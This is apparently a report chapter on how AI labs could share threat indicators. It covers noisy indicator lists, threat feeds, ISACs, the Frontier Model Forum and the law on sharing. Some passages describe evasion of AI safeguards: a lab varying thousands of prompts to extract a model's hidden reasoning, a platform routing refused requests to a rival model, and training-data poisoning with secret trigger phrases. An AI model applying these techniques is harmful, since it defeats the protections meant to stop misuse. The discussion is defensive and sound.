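On 29 December 2016, the White House formally accused Russia of interfering in that year's presidential election. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI released a report on Russian hacking the same day, under the name Grizzly Steppe. The report came with a spreadsheet of internet addresses and file fingerprints, which the White House said would help defenders identify and block Russian malware.

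Robert M. Lee, a former US Air Force cyber specialist who founded the security company Dragos, agreed that Russia was responsible but expected the list to produce many false alarms. He found that more than 30 per cent of the addresses belonged to rented servers, proxies, exit nodes of the anonymity network Tor and similar services. Many unconnected people use such addresses, at the same time or one after another. The spreadsheet gave no dates, so a company that found an address in its logs couldn't tell whether Russian hackers had been using it at the time. It also didn't show which hacking group had used each address, or whether the information came from the government or a security company.

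The spreadsheet's 30 or so file fingerprints could have been more useful, but only two came with the name of a malware family. The report's list of names for Russian hacking groups also included names of malware and "Powershell Backdoor", a general type of tool that many hackers use. Lee suspected that officials had removed most of the useful detail before publication. He later praised an updated version from DHS.

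### The false alarm in Vermont

Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, began scanning for the listed items the next morning. Connecticut Public's *Botched Washington Post Report Launches Burlington Electric Into National Spotlight* (2017) describes what followed. The scan flagged traffic from an employee who went to Yahoo.com to check email. The utility took the laptop off its network and alerted the authorities. That evening, the *Washington Post*, relying on anonymous sources, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont.

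The laptop had no connection to the grid's controls, and federal officials told the utility they weren't sure the threat had come from Russia. In a follow-up quoted by Snopes, the *Post* said officials had seen traffic with the same address elsewhere in the country and that this traffic might be harmless.

A DHS official defended the list to CyberScoop by saying that Russian hackers "hide in the noise" and often use legitimate addresses. That is a good reason to investigate such an address, but also to expect false alarms, because a single connection is weaker evidence of hacking the more legitimate users the address has.

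Burlington Electric had done what the government asked. A leak and a hasty news story turned its alert into a scare, but the list would have taken up the utility's time even without the leak and the story. Hackett (2017) called poor threat intelligence of this kind a costly distraction for security teams with few resources.

### How many alerts are real

A list can catch every infected computer and still be nearly useless. Suppose 50,000 computers connect to a listed address in one week because it belongs to a popular email service, and ten of them contain malware that uses the same service to receive instructions. The list flags all 50,000, so only one alert in 5,000 is real.

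Now suppose the list also includes the detail that the malware contacts the service every six hours. Nine of the ten infected computers fit this pattern, and so do 0.1 per cent of the uninfected ones, or about 50. The defenders miss one infection, but they have only 59 alerts to check, and about 15 per cent of those are real.

The table compares both searches with a search for a server that only the hackers and two researchers use. It assumes each alert takes 20 minutes to check.

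| | Email service's address | Address and six-hour pattern | Hackers' own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected computers flagged | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Innocent computers flagged | 49,990 | 50 | 2 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.02% | 15% | 83% |
| Time needed to check them | 16,667 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |

The same arithmetic applies when a lab searches its accounts for an address that someone else shared. If it bans every match automatically, innocent users lose their accounts too.

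### The Pyramid of Pain

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes attackers, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. The table starts at the top of the pyramid, with the indicators that are hardest for attackers to change.

| Level | Example | Difficulty of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Tricking hotel guests into installing fake updates | Tough |
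| Tools | A custom password stealer | Challenging |
| Network and host artefacts | An unusual service name that malware leaves on a computer | Annoying |
| Domain names | A fake login site | Simple |
| Internet addresses | A rented server | Easy |
| File fingerprints | One version of a malicious program | Trivial |

Most of the Grizzly Steppe spreadsheet came from the bottom two levels. AI is making some of the higher levels easier to change as well. GTG-20006, for example, automated its malware rebuilding and domain registration. Anthropic says this shifts work back onto defenders, who must find each new version. During one intrusion, the hacktivist GTG-50029 had AI build a web backdoor to suit the flaw that had just let the attacker in.

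Hacking techniques have changed less than the files and addresses attackers use. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, so advice about detecting stolen passwords or phishing should stay useful longer than most lists of files and addresses.

However, the pyramid doesn't measure how many innocent people an indicator will flag. Logging in with a stolen password is a technique, so it is at the top of the pyramid, but it can look exactly like an employee's normal login. A server that only the attackers use is near the bottom, yet for a few days it may be the best indicator available.

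### Automated Indicator Sharing

Organisations often exchange indicators automatically. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for describing threats that different organisations' software can read. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a standard way for computers to send and request that information. The current version of STIX lets senders state how confident they are in an indicator and when it expires, but doesn't require either.

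In 2016, the US cybersecurity agency, now called CISA, launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which companies and government bodies exchange indicators. The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The totals include defensive measures as well as indicators.

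| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The service depends heavily on a few contributors. Much of the 2022 fall came from the withdrawal of a federal body that had shared about 9 million items. The 2024 recovery came mainly from one cybersecurity platform, which added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, one public and one for federal agencies. Without the platform's items, the 2024 total would have been 2.3 million at most. If the platform sent the same items to both collections, the total counts them twice.

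AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which in 2024 came to roughly $114,000 per participant for the year. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied. The companies that spoke to the inspector general found the service useful, though satisfied participants may have been more willing to answer. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found that most AIS indicators had too little context for recipients to act on them. A lab that joined a service like this could therefore improve it more by adding a few hundred indicators with explanations than a million without them.

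### Feeds that barely overlap

Many organisations also subscribe to threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators from companies or volunteers. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malware fingerprints, mostly using data from December 2017 to July 2018. It measured the feeds' size, speed, accuracy and coverage, and how much each one added to the others. Most indicators appeared in only one feed. The feeds also varied greatly in size. Among those listing computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, one had 361,004 addresses and another had 1,572.

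Expensive feeds also overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined 420,173 indicators from two leading vendors, covering 2013 to 2018. Such vendors charge around $100,000 to $650,000 a year and restrict who can see their data, but one of the researchers was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. For 22 threat actors that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5 to 4.0 per cent, depending on the type of indicator. The few indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

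The researchers had to work out which of one vendor's groups matched which of the other's, so mistakes in matching could explain some of the gap. But they can't explain why the feeds as a whole also had almost no overlap.

A small overlap between two vendors' lists can mean that both miss most of what attackers use. Suppose each vendor lists 1,000 indicators for the same group and 40 appear in both lists. If the vendors found theirs independently, the second vendor's list is like a random sample of the group's indicators. The first vendor found 4 per cent of that sample, so it has probably found about 4 per cent of the total, which would be roughly 25,000. The true number would be smaller if the vendors have customers in different countries and therefore see different attacks.

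The 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed worried more about wasting analysts' time than about missing attacks. They preferred smaller, carefully chosen feeds to large, noisy ones. Lee had similarly told CyberScoop that businesses wanted fewer alerts and better data.

Newer measurements also find little overlap. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a tool that collects indicators from social media. Each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 per cent of the indicators the tool collected over 31 days. This doesn't show that the indicators were correct, and the tool was first to report only 18.7 per cent of those that appeared in both its results and the feeds.

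*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) ranked mostly free sources by how much coverage each added. Large security vendors' public reports came first, adding 29.6 percentage points. The study didn't test the vendors' expensive feeds, but it cites the low overlap that Bouwman and colleagues found as a sign that paid feeds would add little. That inference seems backwards, because if two feeds barely overlap, someone who has the first would find nearly everything in the second new. Whether the new material is worth buying depends on its accuracy and relevance.

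*Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) advises defenders to keep collecting indicators from many providers, since a breach can go unnoticed until the relevant indicators appear in the feeds. AI labs are promising additional providers because they see attackers preparing. But each extra feed brings more false alarms, so labs need to choose carefully which indicators they share.

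### What labs could share

Anthropic's list for GTG-15001, a Chinese studio that ran a network of fake dating apps, avoids several of Grizzly Steppe's faults. Anthropic included only infrastructure that it believed the studio controlled, and explained what most of it did. One domain, for example, hosted the web app for people the studio paid to pose as matches. Anthropic dated the list's only IP address to April 2026 and identified it as a proxy. It sent other details, such as the identities of the apps' publishers, directly to Apple and Google.

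The apps' brand names are the weakest entries, because a search for "HAVEN" or "LUMA" would find many legitimate businesses. The list also gives two package names, the identifiers phones use to tell apps apart, which should produce far fewer false matches.

In another case, Anthropic published the hashtags that a commercial surveillance platform was tracking and warned that they were not indicators of the platform's operator. Without the warning, someone looking for the operator might have searched for the hashtags and found the people under surveillance instead.

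The table sorts the main kinds of evidence a lab could share. The lifetimes are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Evidence | Who can search for it | How fast it goes stale | Risk to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | Anyone with network logs | Hours to months | Implicates others who share the address |
| Domains | Network owners, email providers, registrars | Days to months | Low, unless the attacker hijacked an honest site |
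| Account details | Labs, email providers, social media platforms | Days for disposable emails, longer for phone numbers | May expose victims of identity theft |
| Payment traces | Labs, banks, card companies | Until the card is cancelled | Reveals spending and may expose owners of stolen cards |
| Prompt text | Labs, and companies that log their own AI use | Minutes, if the attacker rewords it | May contain private or stolen information |
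| Reused instruction files | Labs, and investigators who recover an attacker's files | Weeks to months | Implicates others who use the same public template |
| Behavioural patterns | Mainly labs | Months to years | Low if described generally, but may flag researchers and security testers |

Sharing internet addresses is particularly risky when attackers use residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary households' connections. Anthropic says some of the fraudulent accounts carrying Alibaba's distillation traffic used such proxies. If a lab published those addresses, websites might block innocent households. Anthropic also saw one commercial VPN exit in two of its Chinese surveillance cases, but many other customers may use it.

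Account and payment details are more useful to other labs and to payment companies than to the public. A lab can send another lab a hash of an email address, so they can check whether both have the same address without sending the address itself. This works less well for phone numbers, because a computer can hash every possible number and find the match.

Instruction files can help labs recognise people who return after a ban or move to a competitor. An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates used a master file that gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. Another lab could search for the file's distinctive passages, which would still match after small edits that change the file's hash.

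Even an exact match can implicate the wrong person. In Kenya, a tip from OpenAI about a returning user led Anthropic to an operator who used Claude to produce political posts in batches of 50. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. If an honest marketer copied the template, a search for it would link them to the political campaign.

Behavioural patterns pose a similar problem. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of hacking groups' published behaviours, notes that a combination of common behaviours may identify a group that has no unique ones. But an analyst who requires more behaviours for a match is more likely to miss an attack.

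*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 people who produce and share threat intelligence. Seventeen named protecting sensitive information as a challenge, and 13 named separating malicious indicators from ordinary activity. The paper also tested three language models on these tasks. When prompted to put privacy first, the models found nearly all the identifying details planted in reports. But they recovered only a fraction of the known indicators and had trouble distinguishing attackers' infrastructure from victims'. At a lab, that confusion could put a victim's server on a public list of attackers' addresses, so people should check the lists before they are published.

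### Prompts as indicators

Some researchers want to treat prompts themselves as indicators. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, has proposed the term "indicators of prompt compromise". His open-source tool NOVA can search prompts for particular words or similar meanings, or ask a language model whether a prompt fits a description.

The main difficulty is that attackers can easily reword a prompt. The fraudster in the invented parcel scam might ask for "a polite Dutch message about an undelivered parcel" one day and "a courteous note in Dutch telling a customer that the courier missed them" the next. A search for the first prompt's exact wording would miss the second. A search by meaning would find both, but it would also find requests from honest delivery companies. If 20 fraudsters and 20,000 honest users each send one such request, about one match in a thousand comes from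 a fraudster.

Attackers can also automate the rewording. In one distillation case, a Chinese lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A list of known extraction prompts would have done little to stop this, and publishing the successful ones would have helped other companies copy them.

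Some malicious prompts look harmless. The studio tracked as GTG-15001 gave Claude instructions that read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says that no conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money. Searching for similar instructions would also flag legitimate companion apps, so the studio's domains and package names are better evidence.

Prompts are more useful as indicators when they are part of a program. Malware that queries an AI model while it runs must either contain its prompts or download them, so a security firm may be able to find them in the file. In 2025, the security company SentinelOne searched malware for embedded prompts and API keys. It found MalTerminal, a program that prompted GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for controlling a victim's computer.

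Labs can also look for the output format a program requests, which may stay the same when the subject changes. GTG-54006, the fake news operation in Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts, but its program always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. That combination would help a lab find the operator's next account, until the operator edited the program.

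## Bodies for sharing: bank ISACs, the planned AI-ISAC and the Frontier Model Forum

GTG-15001, the Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps, used models from several AI companies, and each company could see only part of the fraud. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found Claude playing more than 4,700 invented people in chats with at least 25,000 users. The studio had advertised the apps as fully human.

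Claude ran roughly three in four of the profiles users saw. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid for messages, live video calls and social media follows, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. A small model from another company suggested three replies for these workers to choose from, rated the attractiveness of faces, and screened photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model made pictures for the profiles.

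The company behind the small model might have taken the suggested replies for an ordinary typing aid, and the image model's supplier would have seen someone editing portraits. Apple and Google could inspect the apps, but the studio had written code that ran only during their reviews. It had also varied the internal names in more than 20 versions so that the stores wouldn't connect them. Even Anthropic couldn't spot the fraud from the conversations alone.

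Anthropic told the other AI companies how the studio was using their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps had got through review. It doesn't name the AI companies or say what they did next, so outsiders can't tell whether the studio lost access to the other models. There is outside evidence, though, that scammers use several models. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by the American non-profit C4ADS with an Associated Press reporter, found companies building ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scam compounds in South-East Asia.

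A lab may need to warn its competitors even when its own safeguards have worked. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer then built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After that, only the competitor could stop such requests.

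Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected labs, but the developer regained access within days. When users can replace banned accounts that quickly, a single warning soon goes out of date, so labs need a way to keep each other informed. OpenAI also says it has passed indicators from a scam network to industry partners. Neither lab describes a permanent arrangement for these exchanges like the one banks have had since 1999.

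### How banks warn each other

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, collects warnings from organisations in one industry and passes them to the others. In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged critical industries to set up such centres, and financial companies founded FS-ISAC the following year. FS-ISAC is a non-profit that charges fees to its members, which include banks, insurers and payment companies in more than 70 countries.

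Suppose a bank finds that 40 customers who lost money in the invented parcel scam had typed their card numbers into the same web page. It can send the page's address to FS-ISAC under its own name or anonymously. FS-ISAC's analysts check the report, add anything they know from elsewhere and send an alert to members. A second bank searches its records and finds more victims, while a third reports a new page with the same design. The analysts can then describe the whole scam, which no bank could have done alone.

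Anonymity encourages banks to report embarrassing incidents to a group that includes their competitors. But readers of an anonymous report can't judge the sender's record, and they may count two reports from one bank as independent evidence. Analysts at the sharing body can prevent this if they know who sent each report. Anonymity would also protect AI labs less than banks. Thousands of banks have similar systems, but only a few companies make frontier models, and readers would know that a report about misuse of Claude Code came from Anthropic.

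When members share information, they use Traffic Light Protocol labels to show how far recipients may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol and published the current version in 2022. The examples in the table are suggestions for how an AI lab might use the protocol.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
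| Red | Only the people who receive it directly | The name of a victim who is still talking to a fraudster |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Prompts that got past a safety filter |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | A stolen key that attackers are using |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | How a fraudster's apps hide from reviewers |
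| Clear | Anyone | The domain of a fake dating app |

The labels are not legally binding on their own. A member who leaks a red message may stop receiving such messages, but the sender can't take the information back. The labels also do not indicate how reliable a warning is, so a lab would have to add a confidence level.

### Who contributes

Many organisations join sharing schemes without contributing anything. In 2018, US officials said that only six of about 190 non-federal participants in the government's Automated Indicator Sharing service were sending indicators. Some of the six may have been passing on reports from many companies, so there could have been more original sources. Participants have little incentive to contribute because a company that shares a warning pays for an analyst's time and perhaps a lawyer's, while other companies get most of the benefit.

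Members who only receive warnings aren't necessarily a problem. A small credit union may have nothing new to report, but it can still block a scam page that a large bank has found. The problem is organisations that hold back useful information. The Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members are mostly security companies, addresses this by requiring each member to share a minimum amount. The quota discourages free-riding, though members can meet it with material that everyone already has.

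*Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a volunteer coalition that shared information about threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. The coalition had more than 4,000 members, but its list of malicious domains came mostly from existing industry sources, and many of the members' own submissions failed an automated check. Other services had already identified 58.4 per cent of the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1 per cent of those related to the pandemic, so the coalition added most when it focused on the pandemic.

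This is encouraging for AI labs, because their records of how people use models are the kind of specialised information that general threat feeds lack. A group of six labs could also spot a member that never contributed more easily than a group of thousands could.

### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for an ISAC for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, and would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure.

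Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said on 3 February 2026 that a draft memo with several options for the AI-ISAC was circulating within the government, and that he knew of no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he wanted to avoid setting up something too similar to what private companies already had. The government doesn't appear to have launched the centre since.

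It isn't clear whether the planned AI-ISAC would cover people who misuse models. Cybersecurity Dive expects it to help agencies warn businesses about AI-assisted phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models. GTG-1002's hacking campaign would fit that description, but a dating fraud or a propaganda network probably wouldn't, because neither has to attack a computer system.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes an AI-ISAC to address a different threat, tampering with models. AI developers and national security agencies would use it to exchange intelligence. For example, an attacker might plant text in public code so that a model later trained on it obeys a secret trigger phrase. The model's developer is the victim in that case, so investigators would look for corrupted training data and intruders in the developer's network, whereas investigators of GTG-15001 look at paying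 customers. One centre could handle both kinds of work, but it would need different analysts and different rules about customers' privacy for each.

CISA's position makes the plan less certain. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report recommending that the government make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. By November, however, CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI group, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that this could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators.

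### ANCHOR-CI and the July 2026 group

Two other bodies that the government announced in 2026 are easy to confuse with the AI-ISAC. ANCHOR-CI (Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure) lets officials and companies discuss cyber and physical threats. It replaces CIPAC, a partnership council dating from 2006 that the Department of Homeland Security had dismantled. AI misuse could come up at its meetings if it threatened a power company or a hospital, but ANCHOR-CI isn't a body for AI labs to compare suspicious accounts.

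Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that ANCHOR-CI's charter omits CIPAC's liability protections. Those protections let executives discuss incidents without worrying that competition authorities or regulators would use what they said against them. A lab describing a failure of its own safeguards to competitors and officials would have the same worry.

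In July, the White House announced a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes the group's job as sharing information about software flaws that advanced AI systems have found, so that companies can coordinate their responses and avoid duplicating work. The group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House didn't name them. If a criminal used Claude to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the group could help to get the flaw fixed, but its published remit doesn't cover the criminal's account.

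The White House's AI task force may fill part of this gap. At a meeting on 12 November, it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters for its account, says the task force also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. These are only proposals so far, but reports from victims would help labs a great deal, because a lab can rarely see whether an attack worked.

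### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs' own sharing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies set up in 2023. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities specific to frontier AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

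The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* explains these categories. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Threats are attempts to "gain unauthorized access or manipulate frontier AI models". Members may share indicators of threats, as well as information about who is responsible.

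Under that definition, the agreement clearly covers someone who steals a key to Claude, and probably a lab that opens thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation. It is less clear whether it covers a fraudster who opens an ordinary account and asks for a persuasive email, since that person has neither broken in nor manipulated the model. GTG-15001's access to Claude was unauthorised because it came through resellers that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. But if it bought access to the other companies' models openly, its use of them might not have counted as a "threat" under the Forum's definition.

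The members say they have shared information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could be harmless or dangerous. The update doesn't mention sharing information about suspicious accounts or say how many items each member contributed. Members may be sharing such information confidentially, but outsiders can't tell whether all six contribute or one provides most of the material.

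Distillation is the best-documented case of Forum members sharing information about particular adversaries. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models. All three have a commercial reason to cooperate, because each loses business if a competitor copies its model cheaply. They have less to gain from warning each other about a romance scam, and banning the scammer means losing a paying customer.

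The Forum is also limited by its membership, which in June 2026 didn't include xAI, the French company Mistral or any Chinese lab. An attacker banned by all six members could switch to one of those companies' models, some of which anyone can download. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Chinese labs would be the hardest to include, because members accuse several of them of distillation and might reasonably fear that a list of detection methods would help those labs evade them.

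Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that improving existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new ones. A new institution would need time to earn companies' trust. The Forum is one of those existing channels, but its agreement doesn't clearly cover most of the fraud and propaganda that labs report. It also doesn't include banks, phone companies or app stores, which could recognise other parts of these operations.

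The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* also distinguishes sharing information from responding to an incident, in which the affected parties work together in real time to contain the damage. GTG-15001 required a response because the other labs had to act while the studio was still using their models. Lists of active accounts are more urgent to share than collections of jailbreaks, which can wait for a monthly meeting.

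### Lantern

Social media companies already exchange information about individual accounts to combat online child sexual abuse. They do so through Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against such abuse, launched in November 2023. An adult might approach a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and store abuse images on a third service. Without sharing, each company would see only its own part, much as the AI companies did with GTG-15001.

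Lantern's participants share "signals", such as usernames, email addresses, phrases that abusers use and fingerprints of known images. A signal isn't proof that anyone has committed a crime. The company that receives it is supposed to investigate and decide what to do under its own rules. During a pilot, the file-hosting service Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts.

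AI labs could copy much of this for accounts that belong to the same operation. But Lantern's task is easier, because nearly every country bans child abuse images and computers can recognise copies of known ones. Labs may not agree on when political content becomes an influence operation, or when a security test becomes an attack. They would probably do better to start with cases they already agree on, such as scams with identified victims and malware in active use.

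The table compares the bodies by how well they cover the misuse of AI models.

| Body | State in late 2026 | Who takes part | What they share | Does it cover misuse of models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Running since 1999 | Financial companies | Warnings about threats to the industry | Only misuse that affects finance |
| AI-ISAC | Planned | Probably AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies | AI security threats | Probably hacking; other misuse is unclear |
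| ANCHOR-CI | Running | Officials and infrastructure operators | Views on cyber and physical threats | Only as a danger to infrastructure |
| July 2026 group | Announced | AI developers and essential services | Software flaws that AI has found | Not on its published description |
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing since 2025 | Six American companies | Weaknesses in models, attacks on them and dangerous capabilities | Partly |
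| Lantern | Running since 2023 | Technology companies | Signals about child abuse | Only child abuse |

None of these bodies clearly covers GTG-15001. FS-ISAC could warn banks about the payments, and the Frontier Model Forum could help its members find the accounts, but nobody is responsible for linking the payments to the accounts.

### Competition and privacy law

Competition law makes companies nervous about exchanging information with rivals. In 2014, the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem, because the information is mostly technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. Account information can reveal more. If Anthropic warned OpenAI about a large customer and included the number of requests the customer had sent, it would also be disclosing business information. An agreement among labs to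 ban anyone that one of them bans could also look like a boycott. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what labs may share under competition and export control law.

Privacy law is another reason to limit what is shared. The European Union's data protection law recognises preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate reasons to use personal data, but companies must still weigh those reasons against the person's rights and share no more than they need. For example, a lab could usually send a scammer's phone number without sending a month of conversations.

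The main American law in this area is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. It allows companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the government. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the law protects companies from liability for this sharing, including under competition law. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that it has safeguards concerning disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know isn't directly related to the threat.

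The Act is about threats to computer systems and the data on them, so it fits some kinds of AI misuse much better than others. It should cover the domains from which GTG-20006 delivered malware. It is less likely to cover the dating apps' domains, because the studio deceived its users without hacking their phones, and less likely still to cover a fake news site. Distillation falls in between, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, but the distillation campaigns also involved stolen keys and cards.

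Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he would still like Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly. Labs would benefit at least as much from knowing whether the Act protects warnings about fraud.

The Act may expire before this question is settled. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Its latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't.

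Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal of the Act. He wants the renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His critics say he is confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials. His concern would be more relevant if Congress extended the Act to cover influence operations, because labs and officials would then exchange information about political writing.

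The lapses seem to have done little harm to existing arrangements. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing body, said the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Daniel hasn't seen much change either, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. AI labs are new to sharing, so the uncertainty may affect them more than it affects banks or hospitals with years of practice.

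### Innocent users

Shared lists could also turn one lab's mistake into a ban from every major AI service. In 2021, Google closed the account of a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The *New York Times* reported that the police had cleared him, but Google still didn't restore his account. If Google had shared his details and other companies had acted on them automatically, he could have lost his accounts with them too.

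British banks have already run into this problem. Cifas, a fraud prevention body, keeps a database in which members place markers against people they believe have committed fraud. A marker can last six years, and people who have one often struggle to open a bank account. Before placing a marker, a member must have enough evidence to confidently report the person to the police, and Cifas tells other members not to reject anyone because of a marker alone. Even so, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has ordered banks to remove markers they couldn't justify.

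Investigating each match before banning anyone greatly reduces the harm to innocent users. Suppose a lab shares the details of 10,000 banned users, 200 of whom are innocent, and all 200 also use five other labs' services. If those labs ban every match, all 200 people lose access to all six services. If each lab investigates first and repeats the mistake in 5 per cent of cases, each wrongly bans about ten innocent people. The real error rate might be higher, since an analyst who has just received a warning may see an innocent request as confirmation. Deciding separately would also make the labs' cooperation look less like a boycott.

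AI labs could use Cifas's standard of evidence for any signal that identifies a person, and a lower one for domains and malware. Each signal should have an expiry date and a label showing whether the account holder is a suspect or a possible victim of key theft. Users should be able to find out that a warning from another company contributed to their ban, even if the lab can't tell them which company sent it. When a lab reverses a ban, it should tell everyone who received the signal. Labs would have to do this routinely, given how many bans Anthropic alone reverses on appeal.

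## When a lab should report a user to the police or a government

Banning a user only takes away their access to AI models, even if every lab bans them. If the person is planning to hurt somebody, the police may need to know. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June but didn't contact the police until after the attack.

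### What OpenAI saw

Sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain why the company had not reported the shooter's account to the police beforehand. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* adds that the threshold concerned serious physical harm to others, and that the police confirmed OpenAI had approached them after the shooting.

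The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and Mother Jones (2026) reports that some staff debated calling the police before company leaders decided against it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 lawsuits filed in September by people who had been at the school. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the head of that team had no part in the decision and denied that public relations played any role. The statements Bond quotes don't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

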